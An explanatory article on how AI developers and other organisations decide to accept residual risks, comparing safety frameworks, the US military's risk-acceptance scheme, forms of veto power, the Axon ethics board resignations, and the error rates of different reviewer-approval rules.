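# Vetoes and escalation in decisions to accept the risks of an AI system

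## What it means to accept a risk from an AI system

Risk acceptance means deciding that an action's remaining danger is tolerable and going ahead. A company that develops AI makes such a decision whenever it trains, uses or sells a model whose dangers have been reduced but not removed by testing and safeguards. The model might still help someone break into a computer network, or it might delete the wrong records while working for a hospital. People who had no part in the decision may suffer if it turns out badly, so it matters who can block it, how an objection reaches somebody with the power to act on it, and who answers for the outcome when several people have signed off.

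### Assessing and accepting

The usual vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose dictionary of risk terms, Guide 73, defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". SNIA's *risk acceptance*, a dictionary entry from a data-storage trade association, gives the same definition and notes that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. It also notes that acceptance can come with or without "treatment", ISO's word for safeguards and other measures that change a risk. Because the decision must be informed and the risk particular, an executive does not meet this definition by signing a release without knowing what the tests found, or by agreeing to "some risk" in general.

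Before a release, someone accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk owner" for the person responsible for managing a particular risk. The acceptance authority is the person or body entitled to accept a residual risk of a given size. One person may hold both roles, but the head of a cybersecurity team, for example, can own the risk that a model will help hackers without having the right to decide that the company will accept it. ISO/IEC 27005 (ISO/IEC, 2022), a guide to information-security risk, lists the risk owners' approval of a treatment plan and the acceptance of residual risk as separate steps.

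Assessing a risk is a question of fact. ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) notes that people usually describe a risk by its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood, and an assessment can be right or wrong about each of these. Accepting the risk is a decision, and measurement doesn't determine it. Two engineers may agree that a release has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a fatal accident and still disagree about releasing it, because they value the benefits differently or because one of them thinks the company has no right to impose that chance on anybody.

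The ordinary vocabulary of risk doesn't fit that last ground for disagreement well. The terms in ISO's *Risk management* (2022) are meant for "risks faced by organizations", and a firm that accepts the risk of fire in its own warehouse mostly risks its own property, whereas an AI developer accepts risks that fall largely on other people. Campos and colleagues conclude that regulators should in principle set the tolerable level through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft. Its limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. In early 2025 Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a tolerance. Developers set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and outsiders mostly cannot work out what it is.

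In practice, establishing the facts about a model also involves part of the decision to accept its risks, because somebody has to choose the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the finding that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as if they had reached that level when it could not rule this out. A developer that waited for positive proof of danger would reach a different finding from the same tests.

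### When acceptance occurs, and who takes part

A developer accepts risk several times over the life of one model. It accepts risk when it continues training a model that already shows a dangerous ability, when the main worries are theft and misbehaviour in the laboratory. Internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model to write code or run experiments, may begin long before the public hears of it. In a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen customers or testers. General release opens the model to anyone, including people who mean harm, and a developer that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) cannot recall them. A customer, such as a bank, accepts its own risk when it uses the model in a setting that the developer may never have tested.

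Company policies cover these stages unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published policies. Eight include conditions for halting deployment, and seven include conditions for halting development. OpenAI provides for approval of continued development and internal use as well as deployment, but its governance framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model will get around human oversight. An acceptance can also lapse. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

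The parties to these decisions recur throughout the subject:

- The development team builds the model and usually wants to see it released.
- Safety staff test the model, design safeguards and report what risk remains.
- The chief executive runs the company and commonly has the last word on a release.
- The board of directors appoints the chief executive and oversees the company's risks.
- Investors and commercial partners supply money, computing power or customers, and may gain from an early release.
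- An evaluator is an outside body that tests the model or examines the developer's evidence.
- A regulator enforces the law and, in some industries, licenses a product before anyone may sell it.
- The deploying organisation uses the model in its own work or builds a service on it.
- The people exposed may be users, patients, employees or bystanders who have never heard of the model.

### Safety frameworks and the two measures of risk

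A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and when it will hold back a model. The first appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, as METR quoted it in March 2025, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

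A threshold of this sort is based on what a model can do, which is easier to test than the probability that someone will come to harm. Campos and colleagues relate the tolerated risk, the capability threshold and the strength of the safeguards required above it, so that setting any two determines the third. A developer that publishes a threshold and its safeguards has therefore committed itself to some level of tolerated risk, even if it has not calculated that level. METR noted in the same comparison that there was no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk.

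Developers do not all measure the same quantity. Some measure absolute risk, which is all the risk that comes with a model, while others measure marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what other developers' models already impose. The two can differ widely. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1% with no advanced models on the market, 3% with model A alone, 3% with model B alone, and 3.1% with both, since an attacker who has one gains little from the other. Each developer, taking its rival's model as given, finds that its own adds 0.1 percentage points. Together the models add 2.1 points, but the two marginal figures sum to only 0.2, so neither developer counts the remaining 1.9 points when deciding whether to accept the risk.

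If model A will stay on the market whatever happens, the marginal figure is the right one to use. Withholding B would then avert only 0.1 points and deprive the public of whatever good B would have done. But if a regulator or an agreement could restrain both developers, the rival's conduct is not fixed, and the relevant figure is 2.1 points.

The assessment of a model's added risk therefore depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold used the online resources available in 2023. A dated baseline does not change when a competitor releases something dangerous. The test in Meta's framework, as excerpted by METR, is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read naturally, that wording means a competitor's release can bring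 an unchanged model back under the threshold.

### An example from the American military

The US armed forces have an older and more explicit way of assigning the same decision. MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), covers hazards in weapons, vehicles and other equipment. It defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate acceptance authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The definition contains no number, so whether a risk is acceptable depends almost entirely on who has the authority to accept it.

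Engineers begin by giving each hazard a severity. Catastrophic means that it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical includes injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, and losses from $1 million. Marginal (a severity here, with no connection to marginal risk) includes injuries that cost a day's work and losses from $100,000, and Negligible takes in the rest. The engineers then choose a probability level, of which the lowest, Improbable, generally means less than one in a million. The two together give the risk level:

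| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), sets out who may accept each level of risk. The programme manager may accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks require acceptance by an official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks by the acquisition executive of the service or of the whole department. The relevant official must accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard.

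For Serious and High risks, the user representative must also formally concur before the risk is accepted. When equipment enters service, this is the command or agency designated to represent its users; in a test, it is the one responsible for the people and equipment exposed. The representative must be at the same level as the acceptance authority, so that a junior officer doesn't have to refuse a general. Air Force officials said in a briefing to NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, that the rule exists so that operators and maintainers "can prevent acceptance of a risk that they find unacceptable". That amounts to a veto, at least on paper. The rule dates from a Pentagon memorandum of March 2007, according to another presentation to NDIA.

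If engineers rate a potentially fatal brake fault as Remote, the risk is Serious, and accepting it requires a senior official's signature and the users' agreement. If they rate it Improbable, one step lower on the probability scale, the risk is Medium and the programme manager may accept it alone. A manager who is behind schedule therefore has an incentive to prefer the lower rating.

The scheme remains current, with small changes. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, of September 2023, as the latest version of the standard, and the Department of Defense's official index still shows the 2020 version of the instruction. Officials told NDIA that reviewers counted 62 gaps in the standard in 2024 and planned a successor, MIL-STD-882F, subject to approval. The Air Force has also retitled its programme executive officers, effective July 2026, according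 to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*.

### The same scheme applied to an AI release

A developer that wants to sell an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might copy the military scheme. The product lead would be allowed to accept Medium and Low risks, a senior executive Serious ones, and the board High ones.

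One hazard is that the agent corrupts medication records while maintaining a hospital's software, and a patient dies. The severity is Catastrophic. If a limited release suggests that this is likely to happen at some point in the product's life, the probability is Occasional and the risk is High, so the board may accept it only after the hospital concurs. The scheme works tolerably well here because the release supplies some data and the hospital can appoint a representative of suitable rank, although the patients themselves take no part in the decision.

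Another hazard is that a buyer uses the agent to make a pathogen. This falls outside the scheme because the Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm, but the company can easily widen the definition. It would also want more categories for the most severe harms, since one death and a million deaths have the same severity on the military scale. By contrast, OpenAI's "systemic" risks include a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

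Probability is much harder to estimate, because there is no record of past AI-assisted pandemics from which to take a frequency. One expert puts the chance over the model's period of service at one in ten thousand, and another puts it at one in ten million. The first estimate makes the risk at least Serious, so an executive must accept it and a representative must concur. The second makes it Medium, so the product lead may accept it alone. Who gets to decide therefore depends on which estimate is used. Counting only marginal risk could lower the rating further.

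Testing will not settle the disagreement. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure, because (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ falls to 0.05 only when n is near three million. Those trials would have to resemble real use, and attackers look for requests that the testers did not think of. Even a failure rate of one in a million per request may be far too high. If a model answers a billion requests a day and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 31%.

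The standard partly addresses this problem, which had already arisen with ordinary software. It calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and says it cannot be based on historical data. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software exercises. Software that acts on dangerous equipment with no possibility of safe intervention, and whose failure could kill, requires the fullest examination, which consists of analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. If the programme leaves any of this undone, the software's contribution to risk counts as High. The manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment and refer the decision up to the authority who can accept a High risk.

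This rule works well for the hospital agent, and its result is strict. Engineers can read the code around a neural network, but the network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, which nobody can yet analyse as they would code. Their examination is therefore incomplete, and the risk counts as High whatever the product lead believes about the odds. The rule works poorly for the pathogen case. An agent that only supplies information to a human user controls no equipment, and the closest category, "Influential", would leave the default at Medium even for a catastrophic outcome. Capability thresholds suit that case better, provided the developer treats a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out. A hospital can send someone of equal rank to refuse the risk on its behalf, but the people a pathogen would reach have no such representative, and capability thresholds do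 not provide one.

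## What counts as a veto

A veto is the power to block a deployment that others want, when they cannot override the block just by taking the steps they would take anyway to approve a release. Suppose a chief executive approves releases by signing a form. If signing that form also overrules the safety officer, the officer is an adviser, regardless of the job description. If overruling the officer instead requires a two-thirds vote of the board of directors, the officer has a veto that the board can override.

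A veto holds against particular people. The same officer may be able to stop a product manager but not the chief executive, so saying that a safety team "has a veto" is incomplete without saying whom it can stop. The holder of a veto can keep a model off the market but cannot order the company to release one or to build better safeguards, although the threat of a veto will often lead the company to build them.

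Several other powers resemble a veto. To tell them apart, suppose that everyone else wants the release and ask what happens:

| Power | What the holder can do | If everyone else wants the release |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion | It goes ahead |
| Consultation | Insist on a hearing before the decision | It goes ahead after the hearing |
| Delaying power | Hold the release up for a time, or until a condition is met | It goes ahead later |
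| Veto | Refuse | It does not go ahead, unless the others manage an override |
| Reversal power | Undo an approval afterwards | It goes ahead, and may then stop |
| Control of the agenda | Choose which options reach the decision-maker | It goes ahead only if the holder puts it forward or someone else can |
| Power to dismiss | Replace whoever decides | It goes ahead, unless the holder acts in time and the successor refuses |

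The boundary between a veto and other powers is not always sharp. For example, a power to delay a release until it passes a test becomes a veto if nobody knows how to pass the test.

### Formal and real authority

Someone can hold a veto on paper and rarely control the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority", and uses an economic model to show how someone can have one without the other.

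In the model, a principal, such as a board of directors, may choose one of several projects or none. An agent, such as the management, investigates and recommends. The projects all look alike at first, and some are bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than choosing none. With some effort, the principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent has probability e of learning the same. The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the agent's preferences serve the principal.

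An informed principal picks its own favourite. An uninformed principal does best to accept whatever an informed agent recommends, because αB is better than nothing. The principal's expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of the principal's effort.

The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority. Suppose a board understands 10% of releases, the staff understand 90%, and α is 0.6. The board makes its own choice in 10% of cases, and the staff effectively choose in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). In the other 9%, neither side understands the release and nothing goes ahead. If we take α to be the chance that both sides prefer the same project, then in about 32% of all cases (0.81 × 0.4) the board approves something it would not have chosen had it understood.

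In Aghion and Tirole's model, the board won't study harder, even though that is the obvious remedy. As the principal, it works until the marginal disutility of further effort equals (1 − αe)B, so it checks least when it trusts its staff and they are diligent. Overload and urgency reduce the checking further. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the papers before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Closer supervision also discourages staff from finding things out, because they expect the board to overrule them.

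Staff may also withhold information. Let β be the average share of its possible benefit that a subordinate gets when the principal's preferred option is chosen, and let e be the subordinate's chance of working out for itself which option it prefers. The subordinate gains by passing on information that would help the principal investigate only if β is greater than e. For example, a product team with a β of 0.3 and an e of 0.9 does better if the board stays uninformed about a release.

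This applies fairly directly to the board of an AI developer, whose evidence is mostly tests that staff designed, ran and summarised. Real authority can also pass to whoever draws up the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI systems that advise managers, notes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off. If directors are asked only whether to release now or next month, they aren't considering whether to release at all.

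However, the model assumes that the agent's favourite project is worth something to the principal on average, which is why an uninformed principal approves it. That assumption suits ordinary business better than dangerous technology. Suppose a good release is worth 1 to the board, a bad one is worth −L, and 60% of the releases its staff recommend are good. Approving a release without reading the recommendation is then worth 0.6 − 0.4L on average. This is negative if L is above 1.5, in which case the board should refuse any release it doesn't understand.

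A veto holder can also use refusal to obtain information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm the principal, and find that an uninformed principal can then withhold approval until the agent produces evidence ruling that project out. This is why it is useful to put the burden of proof on those who want the release. It works only if the principal can verify the evidence, which may not be possible with a summary of test results from the team that wants to launch.

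### What makes a veto strong or weak

A veto's scope depends on what triggers it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetoes over the military use of AI research, limited to risks on a list drawn up in advance so that nobody can use them to suppress work they simply dislike. Its sample rule covers research that applies directly to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, if the research also has defence funding, an approach from a defence organisation, or a publication that discusses weapons. The rule would not cover a privately funded project with the same application if its publications didn't mention weapons and no defence organisation had yet approached it.

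The outcome also depends on whether reviewers must act to block a project or to approve it. The same paper outlines a university committee of eight that has thirty days to deliberate and needs five votes to veto a project. If the members split four to four or do not vote, the project goes ahead. If the charter instead required five votes for consent, the same split would block the project. Silence therefore amounts to approval under a right to object, but to refusal under a requirement of prior consent, unless the rules treat a missed deadline as approval. The difference matters most when a committee's opponents control its timetable and can delay a vote.

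The power to stop a project after it starts is weaker than a requirement to approve it first. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal that lets the agent start without approval and can reverse the project later at some cost. The principal reverses it only when the loss from leaving it alone exceeds that cost, so smaller mistakes go uncorrected. The cost of withdrawing an AI model rises as customers build products on it, and publishing the weights makes withdrawal impossible.

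Overrides vary just as much. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) examine committees that a company sets up to promote its own ethical conduct. They suggest that the directors could override such a committee by matching its majority. A bare majority of directors, which is enough for most of their decisions anyway, could then override a block passed by six votes to five, but overriding a unanimous block would require all the directors to agree.

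Whether someone can use a veto depends on how secure their position is and what evidence they can see. Schuett and colleagues argue that removing an ethics board member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that no member should be removed over the substance of a decision. They also warn that a company may withhold information from its board, send it late, or bury the important part in a long document. Members who work inside the company can find things out more easily, but they have less protection if they say something unwelcome.

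### Three borderline cases

Suppose a company's rules let a safety committee block any launch, but the product team tells the committee about a launch only after the model is on sale. The committee has no veto, because the launch has already happened. At most it has a reversal power, if it can order a withdrawal. The company could fix this by making every launch wait for the committee's answer, and could enforce that rule by giving the committee one of the keys that the release software needs.

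An adviser who cannot stop anything but whose objections the company must publish has only an advisory power, because the company can still release the model immediately. Publication does make going ahead riskier, since customers may leave and a court may later read the objection. An executive who fears those consequences may give way to the adviser more often than to an officer with a weak veto. The definition classifies powers by what the other parties can do, not by how often the holder gets results. If the company had to publish the objection and then wait thirty days, the adviser would also have a delaying power.

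The hardest case is an officer who can block one release but whom the chief executive would then replace. The officer has a real veto if the refusal is final for that model, but only a power to delay if a successor can approve the same model. Even a real veto can be used only once in this case, so a sensible officer will save it for a release so bad that stopping it is worth losing both the job and the chance to stop something worse later. The officer will therefore approve moderately dangerous models.

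How often a veto has been used is poor evidence of its strength. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but note that people don't make proposals they expect to be rejected. An unused veto may be worthless, or it may have deterred bad proposals. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) proposes a score for the gap between documented and practised authority, but has not yet tested it.

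### Whether review without a veto achieves anything

Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics review needs a veto because it has almost no effect on harmful uses of AI research if reviewers cannot refuse anything.

1. Researchers and institutions already know a good deal about the risks, from ethics statements, impact assessments and the like.
2. Nobody between the laboratory and the eventual user has both the authority and the duty to refuse a harmful use, so each can blame somebody else.
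3. An institution that holds back voluntarily loses money and influence to less scrupulous competitors.
4. Documenting a concern lets people feel that they have dealt with it, even if the decision stays the same.
5. Therefore knowledge of the risks will not prevent harmful uses unless somebody holds a binding power to refuse.

The paper also puts its conclusion in logical notation: if there is ethical knowledge but no authority to refuse, militarisation or abusive deployment follows. Read literally, this is too strong, because a single case in which advice alone stopped a harmful product would refute it.

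An appendix illustrates the premises with numbers. In a chain of n actors, each with probability q of coordinating with the rest, the enforceable share of responsibility is qⁿ⁻¹/n, which is about 13% for six actors with q at 0.95. The appendix models competition by giving an institution with restraint r, whose rivals average R, a payoff of 0.8(1 − r)R + 0.3r − 0.6r². If each institution maximizes its payoff and all choose the same restraint, r is 0.3/(1.2 + 0.8), or 15% of the maximum. The share of harm averted is the product of documentation, enforceability and restraint, so even perfect documentation averts only about 2% of the harm (1 × 0.13 × 0.15).

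A veto does far better in this model only because Sahoo and colleagues assume it will, so the result illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. They set enforceability to 1 whenever a veto exists and set restraint to whatever level the veto requires. If the veto requires 90% restraint, perfect documentation averts 90% of the harm. An uninformed committee, or an officer whom the chief executive can replace, would enforce much less than that.

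Premise 3 also counts against a veto in any single institution. A university whose committee refuses military contracts loses them, as does one that declines them voluntarily. Sahoo and colleagues answer that a universal rule would burden everyone equally. That is fair, but it supports a common rule from funders or governments more than a veto adopted by one university or company.

Institutional review boards, which oversee American research on human subjects, are a close precedent for a veto because researchers may not begin a study without a board's approval. But the boards consider only risks to participants and have no say over what others do with the findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a weaker precedent. It inspects nuclear sites and can refer violations to the UN Security Council, but it cannot impose sanctions itself, and Council members with vetoes can shield their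 allies.

Sahoo and colleagues concede that a government might capture a veto and use it to block research that embarrasses it. They reply that the alternative is no governance at all and certain harm. That is true only if review without a veto achieves nothing. They expect reviews to take 30 to 60 days, which they consider a modest delay in research that lasts years. The delay would be much more significant for a commercial developer that releases several models a year.

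### AI ethics boards and the case of Axon

Most companies with ethics boards have given them only advisory powers. According to Schuett and colleagues, a company can agree by contract to be bound by an outside board, but the worst legal consequence of defying the board is liability for breach. A rich enough company could therefore release the product and pay damages. If the board is inside the company, making its decisions legally binding is very difficult or impossible, and management can disband it. Schuett and colleagues think that binding boards would probably reduce risk more, and expect many companies to resist them for the same reason. In April 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays on Facebook and Instagram but has no power over the release of AI models.

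An advisory board can also apply pressure by publishing its views, its members can resign, and employees or shareholders may take up the cause. Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun weapon and is a leading maker of police body cameras, is an unusually well-documented example of how much such pressure can achieve.

For a while, the board's advice worked. After the board's first report, Axon agreed not to develop face-matching products, given the state of the technology, according to *Axon AI ethics Board*, a page by the Policing Project, the university centre that staffed the board. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. Both cases show that review without a veto can change a company's decisions. The board achieved this with only two official meetings a year, by Schuett and colleagues' count.

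Axon then asked its AI ethics board about drones armed with Tasers, which police might use in place of firearms. The board considered the plan for more than a year, as The Record reported, and in spring 2022 voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot. Because its members knew that Axon might proceed anyway, they also specified controls for a pilot. On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The board had never reviewed that use. Nine of its twelve members resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) records that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only", but that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

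Axon paused the project the same day, according to Balsamo's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022). The resignations had achieved what the vote had not, though not for long. By the time The Markup published *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the company was again describing robots with "less-lethal" payloads as a long-term opportunity. It had also bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, in July 2023 and set up a new advisory council headed by an Axon executive vice president. It still had not shipped a Taser drone. Resignation resembles the veto of the officer who can block only once, since the members used up their influence in a single act and Axon then carried on without them.

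The decision on facial recognition lasted longer. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon cameras that look for about 7,000 people on watch lists. Smith argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. Such an improvement would be a legitimate reason to revisit advice that depended on the state of the technology, but Barry Friedman, the ethics board's former chair, said that Axon should publish its evaluations. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police force's assessment on the day of the announcement and so had little chance to comment beforehand.

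A veto would have stopped the pilot that the board rejected. It would have stopped the June announcement only if Axon had needed the board's consent to start development, because Axon announced that it was developing a product and had nothing yet to deploy. Ryan Calo, another of the members who resigned, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop".

### How a veto affects who gets the post

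Giving a post a veto may change who is appointed to it, because a chief executive has more reason to pick somebody agreeable if the appointee will be able to stop a release. Anyone who wants to give a veto to, say, the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises on releases, should therefore compare the person the company would choose if the chair had a veto with the person it would choose otherwise.

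A company could stop fewer dangerous releases with a pliable officer who has a veto than with an independent-minded adviser who has none. Suppose the adviser notices 80% of dangerous releases and talks the company out of half of those, which prevents 40% of the total. If the officer notices only 30% and blocks every one of those, the company prevents 30%.

One reply is to have the veto holder chosen by someone other than the people the veto would restrain. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose an ethics board's first members, and would let the board choose their successors. Another reply is that withholding a veto doesn't guarantee independence either. Axon's first ethics board was full of independent critics and had no veto, and after most of them left, the company put one of its own executives in charge of the replacement board. Some good candidates will also turn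 down a purely advisory job.

The arithmetic also assumes that the adviser is equally persuasive about every release. Persuasion is likely to fail most often when a release is worth a lot of money, which is also when a veto is most useful. If the dangerous releases are also the lucrative ones, the adviser may talk the company out of far fewer than half of them. If that share falls below 37.5%, the pliable officer does better despite noticing less.

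A company could also separate investigation from the veto. Investigators would look for problems, and a different body would read their reports and decide whether to block. Executives would then have less reason to want timid investigators, but they would still have strong reason to want a timid deciding body. That body would know mainly what the investigators told it, which is tolerable if the investigators' interests are closer to the body's than the product team's are. The objection that executives will appoint someone timid remains strong wherever the chief executive alone appoints and dismisses the holder of the veto.

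## How many approvals to require

A company whose veto holders are independent and well informed still has to decide how many of them must approve. Any reviewer will sometimes approve an unsafe system or block a safe one. Requiring another approval makes the first error rarer and the second more common, so the right number depends on how much harm each error does. It also depends on whether the reviewers judge separately.

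### The two errors under each rule

The usual model comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985; final version 1986), which compares central planning with markets. It describes two ways of choosing projects. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau forwards the projects it approves to a higher bureau, which must approve them too. In a "polyarchy", either of two firms can accept a project, so the second can still accept one that the first rejected. If the reviewers are equally good in both, the polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones.

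Let g be the probability that a reviewer of an AI release passes a safe system, and b the probability that they pass an unsafe one. Suppose for now that n reviewers judge independently.

- If all n must approve, an unsafe system gets through only when every reviewer misses the problem, so the false approval rate is bⁿ. The false block rate is 1 − gⁿ.
- If any one may approve, an unsafe system gets through unless every reviewer catches it. The false approval rate is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ and the false block rate is (1 − g)ⁿ.
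- If k of the n must approve, the chance that exactly j reviewers pass an unsafe system is C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people from n. Adding these terms from j = k to n gives the false approval rate. Replacing b with g and adding from j = 0 to k − 1 gives the false block rate.

With g at 0.9 and b at 0.2, three reviewers produce these results:

| Rule | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems blocked |
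|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three approvals lets through fewer unsafe systems and blocks fewer safe ones than relying on a single reviewer, because one person's mistake no longer decides the outcome. Requiring all three lets through far fewer unsafe systems but blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones.

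### What a split vote is worth

Suppose that one system in ten is unsafe, and let L be the loss from a false approval divided by the loss from a false block. The expected loss per system is 0.1 × L × (false approval rate) + 0.9 × (false block rate). This is 0.02L + 0.09 for one reviewer, 0.0104L + 0.0252 for two of three, and 0.0008L + 0.2439 for all three. Requiring all three beats a lone reviewer once L exceeds about 8, and beats two of three once L exceeds about 23. A company that compared unanimity only with a lone reviewer would therefore choose unanimity when L is between about 8 and 23, even though two of three has a lower expected loss in that range.

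L is the average loss from approving an unsafe system, and most unsafe systems may never cause an accident. If one in a hundred does, the loss from the accident has to be about 2,300 times the loss from a wrongful block before unanimity is the best of these rules.

Sah and Stiglitz offer a neat way to see where such thresholds come from. The rules agree about any project that every reviewer likes or every reviewer dislikes, so the choice between them turns on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth having on average. In the example there are nine safe systems for each unsafe one before anybody votes. A pass is 4.5 times as likely for a safe system (0.9/0.2), and a refusal is 8 times as likely for an unsafe one (0.8/0.1). After a passes and r refusals, the number of safe systems for each unsafe one is therefore 9 × 4.5ᵃ ÷ 8ʳ:

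| Passes | Refusals | Safe systems for each unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 820 |
| 2 | 1 | 23 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.02 |

The company should release when L is below the figure in the last column. Unanimity is the right rule for values of L between 23 and 820, and above 820 even three approvals are not enough. These figures fall quickly if more of the candidates are dangerous. If half of all systems were unsafe, those approved by two votes to one would include only 2.5 safe systems for each unsafe one, so the company should require unanimity once L exceeded 2.5.

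For a risk such as an engineered pandemic, L might be a million. Eight of these reviewers would have to agree before the odds justified a release, and together they would block 57% of safe systems. Three better reviewers, who still passed 90% of safe systems but only 1% of unsafe ones, would meet the same standard while blocking 27%. For such extreme risks, then, improving the tests helps more than adding reviewers. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best committee size and level of consensus for the general case in which each evaluation is costly.

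### How reviewers respond to the rule

g and b probably depend on the rule, although so far they have been held constant. In a chain of three reviewers, each sees only what the earlier ones have passed, so if one in ten systems reaching the first is unsafe, about one in 41 reaching the second is, and about one in 180 reaching the third. The later reviewers therefore have good reason to pass a doubtful case that a lone reviewer would refuse, and so does the first, who knows that two colleagues will check again. The incentives are the opposite in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, where each firm knows that some of what it sees has already failed elsewhere and that nobody will recheck its decision. They find that reviewers there set a stricter standard.

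Suppose the three reviewers relax their standards until each passes 97% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones. Requiring all three to approve now gives 6.4% false approvals and 8.7% false blocks, instead of 0.8% and 27.1%. That trade-off may be sensible, but the danger is that the board believes the false approval rate is still 0.8%.

Adjusting standards can reverse the ranking of the rules. With fixed standards, a worse pool of projects favours the hierarchy. But in an example from Sah and Stiglitz, reviewers choose their standards, a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, and observation errors are spread evenly over a range. The polyarchy then earns more whenever fewer than half of the projects are good, because both systems tighten their standards and only the polyarchy gives rejected projects a second review. The equal gains and losses make the example a poor guide to catastrophic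 risks, but it shows that a dangerous pool of candidates is not by itself a reason to add vetoes.

Sah and Stiglitz show that accepting a project unless somebody vetoes it is equivalent to requiring everybody's approval, as long as communication costs nothing. In practice, messages go astray and people miss deadlines, so it matters how the rule treats silence. Suppose each of the original three reviewers fails to answer 10% of the time. If silence counts as approval, each reviewer lets through 28% of unsafe systems, and the rate of false approvals when all three must approve rises from 0.8% to 2.2%. If silence counts as refusal, that rate falls to 0.6%, but the company blocks 47% of safe systems.

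### When reviewers share a mistake

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which will often be false in an AI company. A safety team, a security team and an executive may all rely on the same report of one set of tests. If the testers failed to draw out one of the model's dangerous abilities, all three will miss it.

Suppose a flaw in the shared evaluation makes all three reviewers miss an unsafe system 10% of the time, and each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 20%. Each reviewer then misses one unsafe system in nine when the evaluation is sound. If all three must approve, the false approval rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%, nearly thirteen times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same report would lower this rate to 10.0% and raise the false block rate from 27% to 34%.

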